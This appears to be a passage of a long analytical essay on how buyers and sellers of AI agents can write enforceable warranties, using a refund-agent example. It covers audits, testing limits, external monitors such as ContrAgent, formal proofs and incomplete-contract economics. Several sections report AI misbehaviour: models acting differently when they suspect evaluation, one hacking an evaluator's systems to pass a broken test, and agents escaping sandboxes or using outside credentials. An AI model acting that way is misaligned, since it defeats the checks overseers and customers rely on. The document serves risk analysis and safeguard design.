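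The parties can also combine three months of audits without any extra testing. With a limit of 75 errors in 1,500 cases, the 96% agent fails about 2% of the time and the 94% agent passes about 5% of the time. The drawback is that two good months can delay detection of a bad third one. Alternatively, a seller that believes its agent is 96% accurate can promise only 94%. If it is right, the agent will fail a 500-case monthly audit about once every 85 months.

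All these figures assume the reviewer is always right. Suppose the reviewer mislabels 2% of decisions at random. An agent that is correct 96% of the time then appears correct only 94.2% of the time (0.96 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.02), and fails roughly three audits in four. A second reviewer for every disputed error would probably help both sides more than doubling the sample.

### Where testing runs out

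Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considered systems such as flight controls, where the tolerable failure rate may be one per billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines running in parallel would still need more than 300 years.

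Butler and Finelli argued that building two versions of a program to check each other does not reduce the testing needed. If each version fails once in 1,000 cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million. But they objected that independence cannot simply be assumed, and that demonstrating it at these rates takes as much testing as the finished system would need.

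A seller of AI agents might propose the same thing, with a second company's model checking the first. Recent evidence suggests the seller can't count on the two models failing independently either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models simple questions in families of four close variants. In families where at least three models failed, the most-failed variant accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with 43% if each model had failed a random variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A second model would still catch some errors, but the seller can't multiply the two failure rates and promise the result.

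Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose a system has run for a time *t* without failing, and nobody had any view about its failure rate beforehand. On a standard way of expressing that ignorance, the chance that it also runs for a further time *s* without failing is

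*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half. The same formula is approximately correct for counted cases. After 1,000 clean refund decisions, the chance that the next 1,000 are also clean is 50%, and the chance that the next 10,000 are is 9%. To be much more confident, the parties need other grounds for trusting the system, such as long experience with similar ones. Sellers of language models have little such experience, because each new model differs from the last in ways they are still discovering.

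Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem, even though they have more data than almost any other AI company. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that showing a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles. The rule of three gives a similar figure. If roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven, a car maker needs about 300 million miles without a death to support the claim that its cars do no worse.

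Whether this should worry the retailer depends on how much harm a failure would do. One wrong $80 refund in a million decisions doesn't matter. But if the agent has a one-in-a-million chance per decision of deleting the customer database, then at 120,000 decisions a year, the retailer has an 11% chance of losing the database in any given year. Ruling out that risk by testing would take as many requests as the retailer gets in 25 years, so any promise about it has to be based on something other than a test score.

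### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

An agent that handles a request properly once might still fail on the same request one time in 200, but the tester records only a success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these hidden failure rates, which vary between requests, to predict failures in a much larger set of requests than the one tested.

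Jones and colleagues start by estimating each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can estimate this by running the request many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. Most requests have a probability close to zero, and most of the danger comes from the few with the highest values. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), take the ten highest scores in the test set, and fit a straight line between those scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is. They extend the line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of requests.

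Suppose the retailer fears that the agent will reveal one customer's address to another. In 1,000 test requests, the riskiest 1% each have at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing this, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 100. These chances are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², so the exponent shrank in size by a third when the requests became ten times rarer. The straight line assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step. For the worst request in 10,000, the forecast exponent is −1.33, a chance of about 4.6%. For the worst in 100,000, it is −0.89, or about 13%, though the tester may not have seen any leaked addresses.

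Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 (2.4 powers of ten) for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. 72% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. Their method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time. Their method did better on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, where its forecasts of the worst probability were off by five percentage points on average.

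This is an improvement on a test with no failures, which doesn't show how the risk is distributed, but it is still a weak basis for a warranty. A seller who forecasts one leak in 100,000 decisions might see one in 10,000, and about a third of the errors are underestimates. Measurement could also be expensive for anyone without access to the model's word probabilities. Estimating chances near 1 in 1,000 takes several thousand runs of each request, so testing 1,000 requests could take several million runs. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping requests early if they seem unlikely to produce a failure, which would reduce the cost considerably.

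The largest forecasts by Jones and colleagues covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when that source changes. For example, customers who learn that a certain complaint produces a refund will send more complaints like it. The forecast might be more useful to the seller as a warning sign than as a promise. Jones and colleagues point out that a developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live use, and a rise would give the seller some warning before the first address leaks.

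### When the test cases are the wrong cases

A larger test reduces random error but doesn't correct for unrepresentative cases. If a system scores 95% on 100,000 cases, the margin of error is about 0.14 percentage points, but if those cases are easier than real requests, its true success rate could be 90%.

The best-known example is a model that Epic, a medical records software company, supplied to American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual score for such a model is the chance that it ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, measured 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold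 they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

A hospital can lower the threshold to catch more sepsis, but this also causes more false alarms, and the 0.63 stays the same because it covers all thresholds. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. A seller's figure is useful to a buyer only if the seller counted the same thing the buyer cares about. A hospital with a contractual promise of 0.76 would have had to show that the promise applied to its own patients and its own definition of sepsis.

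With 98% accuracy on ordinary requests and 60% on messy ones, the refund agent's overall accuracy stays above 95% only while messy requests make up less than 7.9% of the total. The reviewer could score the two kinds separately and weight them by their share of the month's traffic. Unlike a single percentage, separate scores would also show whether a bad month came from a worse agent or from harder requests.

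Another mismatch is in how often a task has to succeed. Most tests give a model one try at each case. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four variants in a family correctly on four separate tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
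| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first and last models are 6.6 points apart on a single try and 29.4 points apart when all sixteen answers have to be right. The scores in the second column are still much higher than they would be if errors were independent. A model with a 97.8% chance of being right on each independent try would get all sixteen right only 70% of the time. The models' errors instead cluster on particular questions. Averaged across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

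These two sorts of error matter differently to the retailer. If the agent always misreads 03/11, every customer with such a date is affected, but once somebody notices, the seller has one identifiable fault to fix. If the agent decides the same request differently from one day to the next, customers can profit by trying again. Suppose a bad claim has a 4% chance of approval each time. A customer who submits it ten times has a 34% chance of getting the money, unless the retailer blocks repeated claims. An audit that samples decisions would count these approvals as ordinary errors and could miss that they came from resubmitted claims.

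Clustering also weakens the rule of three, which assumes independent cases. For the twelve best models, the correlation between failures within a family was between 0.09 and 0.20. If a seller built a 500-case test from 125 requests with four variants of each, and the correlation was 0.20, the test would carry about as much information as 313 independent cases. Buyers should be wary of large test sets produced by rewording a small one.

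The scores Kelly and colleagues report aren't everyday error rates, though, because they kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete, so the questions can't have been picked to defeat those 16 in particular. For the retailer, the most useful finding may be that visual mistakes caused 73% of the wrong answers and that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Testing an agent on typed complaints would reveal very little about how well it judges photographs of broken lamps.

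General benchmarks are even further from a buyer's work. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three that try to measure paid digital work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so a high score doesn't show that a model could do a whole job. In November 2026 their employer, Epoch AI, published Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six, including the two that lead Epoch AI's benchmark index, fell short of the standard it sets for employees.

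That result is about research, and one small organisation's standards may be unusually strict. An earlier Epoch AI report, from October, found that models handled well-defined tasks reliably and failed on open-ended ones. Deciding a refund against a written policy is a well-defined task, which helps the seller, but it is less well defined in practice than in a test file where each case comes with a receipt, a date and a clear complaint. If the agent has to find the order first, or ask the customer what went wrong, the test should include that work.

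Using live data instead of a prepared test leads to different mistakes. Lin and colleagues warn that companies and regulators often collect operating records to monitor a system, then treat them as measures of how good it is. For example, companies can't be ranked by California's reports of human drivers taking over from self-driving cars, because each company chooses different roads and testing plans. Lin and colleagues want anyone making such a comparison to state what counts as an event, how much opportunity there was for it to happen, in what conditions, and who recorded it.

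A seller might offer the retailer such a record, for example that customers complained about only 0.3% of the agent's decisions. The retailer can learn little about accuracy from this figure. Customers who receive money they aren't owed don't complain, so the count includes almost no wrongful approvals. Some customers who are wrongly refused give up without writing in. The reviewer's random sample avoids both problems because it includes decisions whether or not customers complained about them.

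### Models that suspect a test

This section has so far assumed that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which the parties can't take for granted with recent models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. AISI's tests also found that models sometimes act differently depending on whether someone is watching. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found some of the properties weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the findings, says that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

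A model can suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) separates evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, how far its behaviour stays the same regardless. A buyer can tolerate awareness but needs invariance. cheema criticises Anthropic for publishing figures on how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests but hardly anything on how much, or in which direction, this changes the results.

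Research is mixed on whether models behave differently when they detect a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that how well a model detects a test can differ substantially from how much it changes its behaviour as a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested shifted its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that test results can be wrong in either direction, because a model may behave well if it thinks someone is checking, or badly if it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

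According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The same problem could make an acceptance test misleading. Suppose the refund agent decides 98% of requests correctly when it suspects a test and 94% otherwise. If it suspects the acceptance test, it will almost certainly pass 1,000 cases with a 95% pass mark, and testing 10,000 cases would only make the parties more confident that the rate is 98%.

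A gap that large seems unlikely for refund decisions, since the agent has no obvious reason to read receipts less carefully outside tests. It is more plausible for conduct, such as whether the agent gives in to threats or reports its own mistakes. The retailer can check by running the same requests in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary traffic. With 2,000 requests in each version and accuracy around 96%, the difference has a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The check works only if the second version looks ordinary to the model, and the retailer can't be sure that it does.

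Models can also pass a test by cheating. AISI describes a cybersecurity test that its staff had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve honestly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert. A refund agent connected to the retailer's files might find the folder with the agreed answers, so the reviewer should keep the answers where the agent can't reach them.

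The monthly audit avoids most of these difficulties. The reviewer picks 500 decisions after the agent has made them, so the cases are real requests in their real proportions, and the agent can't tell from a request whether its decision will be reviewed. But by the time the reviewer finds an error, the money has already gone out. The retailer might use the acceptance test only to screen out gross faults, and hold back part of the price until the agent has passed its first three months of audits.

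## Promises limited to stated tasks and conditions

A payment system can block a wrong payment before it goes out, whereas an audit finds it only after the money has gone. Suppose the retailer's payment system rejects any refund above $200. If the agent requests a $5,000 refund because of a fault, a customer's trick or an ability nobody knew about, the system will still reject it. The seller can therefore promise that no refund will exceed $200 without knowing what else the model can do.

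A seller can promise what will be true of a model while stated conditions hold, and promise nothing about the rest of the model. The parties then don't need to know all of the model's abilities and failures at signing, contrary to what the sceptic assumed. But the promise depends on its conditions, and a newly discovered ability can make one of them false.

### If the assumptions hold

Engineers call this an assume-guarantee contract. If the assumptions *A* hold, then the guarantee *G* holds:

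*A* → *G*

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this form to AI agents. In one example, the assumption *A* is that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may pay, and the guarantee *G* is that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. An agent satisfies the contract if *G* holds in every possible run where *A* holds.

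Under the last part of that definition, an agent that pays out $850 after the policy service sends a wrong limit of $900 has kept its contract. A seller that adds "customers describe their problems truthfully" to *A* has promised very little about a refund agent. The retailer should keep the list of assumptions short and accept only those that somebody can check afterwards. The monitoring program built by Xiao and colleagues reports failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, which would at least give the parties a record to use in a dispute.

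Programmers also divide promises by when they must hold, using design by contract, a method Bertrand Meyer introduced in the 1980s. A precondition must be true before an operation starts, a postcondition must be true when it ends, and an invariant must stay true throughout. For a refund request, the precondition might be that the agent has found the order and a readable receipt. The postcondition might be that the agent has recorded one decision with a reason. The invariant might be that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid for it.

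In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) adapts the method to agents, whose answers vary. The postcondition becomes a set of acceptable outcomes, which can include passing the case to a person. Software outside the model enforces the invariants. Song also warns against treating missing evidence as a negative finding. If the order database times out, that doesn't show that the customer bought nothing, so the agent should escalate the request rather than refuse it.

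Some promises also need a deadline, because without one an agent can't break them while it is still running. If an agent promises to "send every customer a confirmation," a missing message might still arrive. Adding "within 24 hours" means the agent breaks the promise if it hasn't sent the message by then. "Never pay before approval" needs no deadline, because the agent breaks it as soon as it pays without approval.

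### What the $200 ceiling covers

The payment system pays the amount the agent requests if it is $200 or less, and otherwise pays nothing. A single payment therefore can't exceed $200, whatever the agent sends. This argument doesn't depend on the model's capability, so the elicitation gap doesn't affect it, and the limit holds without version pinning even if the model changes.

However, the agent could approve all 10,000 monthly requests at $200 each and pay out $2 million without exceeding the ceiling. It could also refund $1,000 on one order in five payments. The retailer can add invariants that cap total refunds per order and per month. If valid refunds usually come to $700,000 a month, a monthly limit of $800,000 would cut the maximum payout by 60%. But after a product recall, the same limit would block valid refunds.

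These limits don't ensure that the agent's decisions are correct. It could satisfy all of them by refusing everybody, so the retailer still needs the 95% accuracy promise and the monthly audits. The accuracy promise is largely a guarantee about the model, unlike the ceiling, which is a guarantee about the software around it.

| | $200 ceiling | 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Reading, testing or proving the payment code | Labelling a sample of decisions |
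| Effect of a harder mix of requests | None | Accuracy may fall |
| Effect of a new model | None, if the payment system stays the same | The parties have to test again |
| Effect of a newly found ability | None, unless it opens another route to the money | Accuracy may rise or fall |

Software limits work best against rare disasters. Testing could not rule out a one-in-a-million chance that the agent deletes the customer database, but the retailer can give the agent read-only access to it. The retailer can also cap the agent's spending on computing, as *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes, although stopping a model halfway through a response requires support from the model's provider.

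### Cars, the AI Act and medical devices

Makers of automated vehicles already limit what they promise to an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed the driving system. These can include roads, weather, speed and time of day. California's 2023 permit for Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot limited it to certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour. A car can check most such conditions with a map, a clock and a speedometer, and ask the driver to take over when one is about to stop being met. An AI agent that handles refunds can check the amount and the currency, but it has no similar tool for detecting an unusual complaint.

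*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. Skill at matching photographs would not count towards the performance of an agent sold only to decide refunds. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use", as described in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A salesperson's claims can therefore widen the purpose, much as they can create an express warranty.

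Under the Act, high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives no figure, but it requires providers to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions of use. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer would still have to negotiate its own accuracy figure.

The accuracy duty isn't in force yet either. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard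 for the Act, on quality management. The rest were still in development, so providers don't yet have a full set of official methods to follow.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, says that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern. The Act also requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a certain kind of change to the system. If the retailer's engineer discovers that the agent can match photographs, that alone would not count, because the agent has not changed. Using the agent to accuse customers of fraud might count, because that would change its purpose.

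The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with change more directly. The maker of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the device's AI. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. Once the agency authorises a plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new application for each one, though Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some modifications still require one. (The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes that the provider fixed in advance, at the first assessment, are not substantial modifications.)

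According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a plan has three parts: a description of the modifications, a protocol with acceptance criteria, and an assessment of benefits and risks. The retailer could copy this structure. Its contract might let the seller rewrite the agent's instructions for reading dates if the new version decides at least 95% of 2,000 stored requests correctly and does no worse than the old one on foreign orders. The seller would also have to state what else the change might affect.

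The makers of Fibresolve, an AI system for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs, updated it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the old one for sensitivity (the share of sick patients a test identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). The makers also kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that subgroups of patients did not get worse results than before.

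Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. More than half of those 28 were radiology devices. A plan also covers only changes that the maker can describe, so it suits a device with one diagnostic job better than a model whose next version may behave differently on many tasks.

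### Contracts that software can enforce

Researchers have recently proposed ways to enforce such limits while an agent works. ContrAgent, a program by Xiao and colleagues, turns written rules into a monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out. If a rule requires approval before a refund and sets a limit of $42, the monitor blocks a $50 refund even if it has been approved. The monitor doesn't use a language model to make this check, so the same sequence of actions always gets the same verdict.

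The tests of ContrAgent covered customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. The written policy permitted some of the tasks and forbade others.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Typical extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy written in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 seconds |
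| Second model judges each action | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 seconds |

With a weaker model, the version with the policy in its prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is good evidence that a guarantee enforced outside the model can hold when the model changes. But the benchmark's policies were explicit rules with numerical thresholds, and few retailers have refund policies that precise. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of, so an independent trial would be valuable.

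The monitor also misses errors of meaning. It can enforce a refund limit, but it can't check whether the lamp in the photograph is the one the customer bought. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which an outsider had hidden instructions in emails and other material that agents read. Across 22 models, rules written without knowledge of the attacks cut the success rate from 18% to 5.3%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no malicious action for the monitor to block. For example, the agent gave the attacker's answer in its reply. In the others, the agent took an action whose details all looked legitimate.

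*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and requires the agent to submit a machine-checkable proof that each action is permissible. A program called the Airlock runs the action only if the proof is correct. In the paper's example, a travel agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a rating of at least 7, and send a passport only to the consulate. The agent can divide the budget in any way, because it has to prove only that the next payment does not take the total over €2,000.

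The paper's mathematical result covers any agent, including a malicious one, and its proofs have been checked with the software Lean. But the paper doesn't test whether real agents can find the necessary proofs fast enough to be useful, or at what cost. It also acknowledges that a contract may specify the wrong thing. For example, a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates permits a useless trip.

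*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested an assumption behind guarantees for several agents working together. An earlier version of the framework multiplied the agents' reliabilities, which requires their failures to be independent in a particular sense. In 18,000 trials where one agent handed work to another, two copies of the same model both failed in 90% of the trials in which either failed.

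Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to check the first, and each is wrong on 5% of requests. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of requests. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would be wrong on about 4.7%, so the second agent would catch very few of the first agent's errors. The 90% figure comes from one fairly small model, and using two different models reduced the overlap.

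In *ECM Contracts*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) wrote contracts for robot software modules from the modules' published interfaces, then checked whether the contracts would have predicted bugs that other people had documented. The contracts predicted 10 of 32 bugs in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, more than simpler checks did, and raised no false alarms on the compatible modules used for comparison. Written assumptions therefore caught some real failures but missed many others. Qin and colleagues found no documented bugs to support the parts of their contracts about permissions, which probably matter most for a refund agent.

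Song offers only a method, illustrated with a set of test cases and an invented workflow. The paper states that neither is a controlled experiment.

### The case for proof

A mathematical proof can cover every input its assumptions allow, including ones no tester would think of. In the 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed such guarantees for AI systems. Their approach needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

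For the $200 ceiling, the world model, specification and verifier are all simple. The world model describes the payment system, the specification is that no payment exceeds $200, and the verifier examines a few lines of code. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the retailer could accept a long proof from a machine it doesn't trust, as long as it trusts the small program that checks the proof.

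Cost used to be the main practical objection to formally verifying software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after patching bugs it had found. A seller may soon be able to afford to verify payment code that would once have been too expensive to verify.

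Those proofs have conditions too. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover programs with several threads, larger inputs or other kinds of error. This is still a good guarantee, but its users have to read the conditions as carefully as the result.

Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson, in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that most of the dangers people worry about cannot be modeled in enough detail. The refund agent has this problem because no formula determines whether a lamp arrived broken or the customer dropped it. Ciliberto and colleagues allow an agreed expert, such as a fixed model with a fixed prompt, to settle such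 questions, but then the proof shows only that the expert gave an answer, not that the answer was right.

Both sides seem correct, but about different promises. Proof is becoming practical for supporting limits on payments, permissions or data, where other software defines what counts as a breach. It helps much less with the 95% accuracy promise, which depends on facts about lamps and customers. Even for the payment limit, the proof doesn't establish that its assumptions match the retailer's actual systems.

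### When an assumption fails

The $200 ceiling depends on at least four assumptions:

1. The agent can move money only through the payment system.
2. The agent can't change the limit or obtain the password of someone who can.
3. The payment system has no flaw that would let the agent get round the limit.
4. No employee pays more on the agent's word.

A new ability could undermine any of these assumptions. Someone might give the agent a tool for issuing discount codes, and it could start compensating customers with $900 codes. It might find an administrator's password in the old claims files, or hack well enough to exploit an old flaw in the payment software. It might also write such a convincing email that a clerk pays $900 by hand. In the hacking case, an assumption that was safe with last year's model no longer is, even though nobody has changed the software.

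If the payment code correctly enforces the limit under these assumptions, the agent can cause a larger payment only when at least one of them fails. The risk is therefore no greater than the sum of the individual risks:

P(payment above $200) ≤ P(1 fails) + P(2 fails) + P(3 fails) + P(4 fails)

If a proof relies on four assumptions and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 4%, however good the proof is. This limit holds whether or not the failures are independent. But the 1% figures are guesses, and the parties can't estimate the chance of an undiscovered hacking ability by sampling refund requests.

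According to a December 2026 Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Those environments were supposed to limit what the agents could reach, much as the payment system is supposed to limit the refund agent. A seller therefore has some reason to worry that such a limit could fail, though the disclosures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary business software.

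According to Anthropic figures reported by Help Net Security in November, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, the closed area where it was meant to work, in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, so the 3.1% is closer to a measure of how often the model uses a gap in the sandbox than an estimate of the risk in a well-built system. This is a large improvement, but even the lower rate would be far too high for a retailer that relied on the agent to stay within its limits to protect the retailer's money.

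The retailer should therefore rely on facts about its own computers rather than assumptions about how the model will behave. An engineer can check today that no machine the agent can reach stores a password that can raise the limit, and can check again whenever someone connects a new tool. An assumption that the agent will not look for passwords can become false with the next update or clever prompt. Ciliberto and colleagues follow the same principle, since none of the assumptions behind their guarantee concerns the agent's intentions. Their guarantee does require the Airlock to isolate the agent completely, which is a demanding condition for a refund agent that sends every customer's message to an outside company's model.

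Adding a limit further from the agent also helps. If the retailer's bank rejects refunds above $200 from that account, an agent that took over the payment system would still have to get past the bank. The retailer could then ask the seller to guarantee the payment system and rely on the bank for the second limit. Neither limit would stop a clerk from paying a larger refund from another account at the agent's request, so the retailer would also need a rule that a second employee checks the order, not just the agent's email, before approving anything above $200.

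## Who pays for failures nobody described

Spending limits reduce what an unknown fault can cost the retailer, but the agent can still waste a lot of money without exceeding them. Nobody can list every fault a language model might have, so a contract can't specify who pays for each one. Economists have studied contracts with gaps of this kind since the 1980s.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

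*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) lists three common explanations for gaps in contracts. A court may be unable to verify facts that both parties can see. The parties may fail to foresee an event, or be unable to describe it. Or they may foresee it but find it too expensive to write down. All three apply to the refund agent. Its rudeness would be hard to prove, nobody foresaw the trouble with 03/11, and no retailer would pay a lawyer to list every date format.

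*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) separates specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which let the owner of the asset decide anything the contract doesn't mention. If a publisher orders a fixed number of copies and then wants more, the printer can refuse or charge a higher price, because it owns the press. The seller of a hosted AI agent is in the same position. When the retailer finds that the agent can match photographs of broken lamps, the seller decides whether to support that use and what to charge.

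Residual rights also affect what people do before any gap appears. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine, under a contract that doesn't define purity closely. Ten years later, the mine can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. Economists call this hold-up. The plant's owners may expect it without knowing that ash will be the issue, and so build at an equal distance from several mines despite higher transport costs.

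The retailer faces the same choice if it considers spending $60,000 to rebuild its returns system around one seller's agent. The new system would save $100,000, but only with a later change that the contract doesn't mention and only the seller can make. If the companies split the $100,000 equally when the change is needed, the retailer gets $50,000 back on its $60,000 and loses $10,000. Expecting this, it doesn't rebuild, and the two companies together miss a gain of $40,000.

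Hart's power plant could avoid hold-up by buying the mine. The retailer can't buy Anthropic, but it can insist on owning the agent's instructions, the test cases and the logs, or run a model with published weights on its own computers. But a seller has less reason to make improvements if it must hand them all over.

The parties can also divide bargaining power by setting rules for offers. Hart describes a result from his 1988 paper with John Moore, in which the contract leaves out the quantity, quality and price of coal. Any coal delivered without a signed price counts as a gift, so the mine accepts an offer barely above its costs. A retailer might similarly reserve the right to name a price for new features, which the seller could only accept or refuse. But the seller would then gain almost nothing from finding cheaper ways to build them.

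### Can the parties describe the loss instead of the cause?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that an inability to describe events need not hurt the parties at all. People ultimately care about gains and losses, so a contract can specify those and leave the physical details until the event has happened. The argument has five main premises:

1. At signing, the parties can attach probabilities to their possible gains and losses.
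2. When an event occurs, both of them can see it and know what it is worth to each.
3. A court can then check whether a proposed action is feasible.
4. The contract gives equivalent results for any two events that differ only in ways that don't affect the parties' preferences.
5. The parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate.

Maskin and Tirole proved that, under these conditions and some technical ones, the parties can do as well as if they had described every event in advance. The court doesn't need to know what anything is worth, because a system of challenges and fines makes lying unprofitable.

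Hart gives a simple version that also works for the refund agent. Customers start sending videos of damaged goods, and the retailer wants the agent to judge them, at a price that depends on the seller's costs. The seller announces costs of $50,000. The retailer believes they are $30,000 and challenges the claim. The seller must then pay a large fine to a third party and is offered $40,000 to do the work. If its costs are $30,000, it gains $10,000 by accepting, which exposes the lie, and the retailer collects the fine. If they are $50,000, the seller refuses, and the retailer pays a fine for its false challenge. Knowing this, the seller announces its true costs, and the retailer has no reason to challenge.

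Maskin and Tirole also show where their result fails. In one example, a worker's widgets come out blue after hard work and red after shirking, and the buyer doesn't care about the colour. A contract that mentions colour can tie pay to blue widgets, so a hard worker doesn't lose money when quality is poor by chance. If nobody foresaw the colours, pay has to depend on quality, and the worker bears that risk. No game of challenges can recover the missing information later, because colour doesn't affect what either side wants by then.

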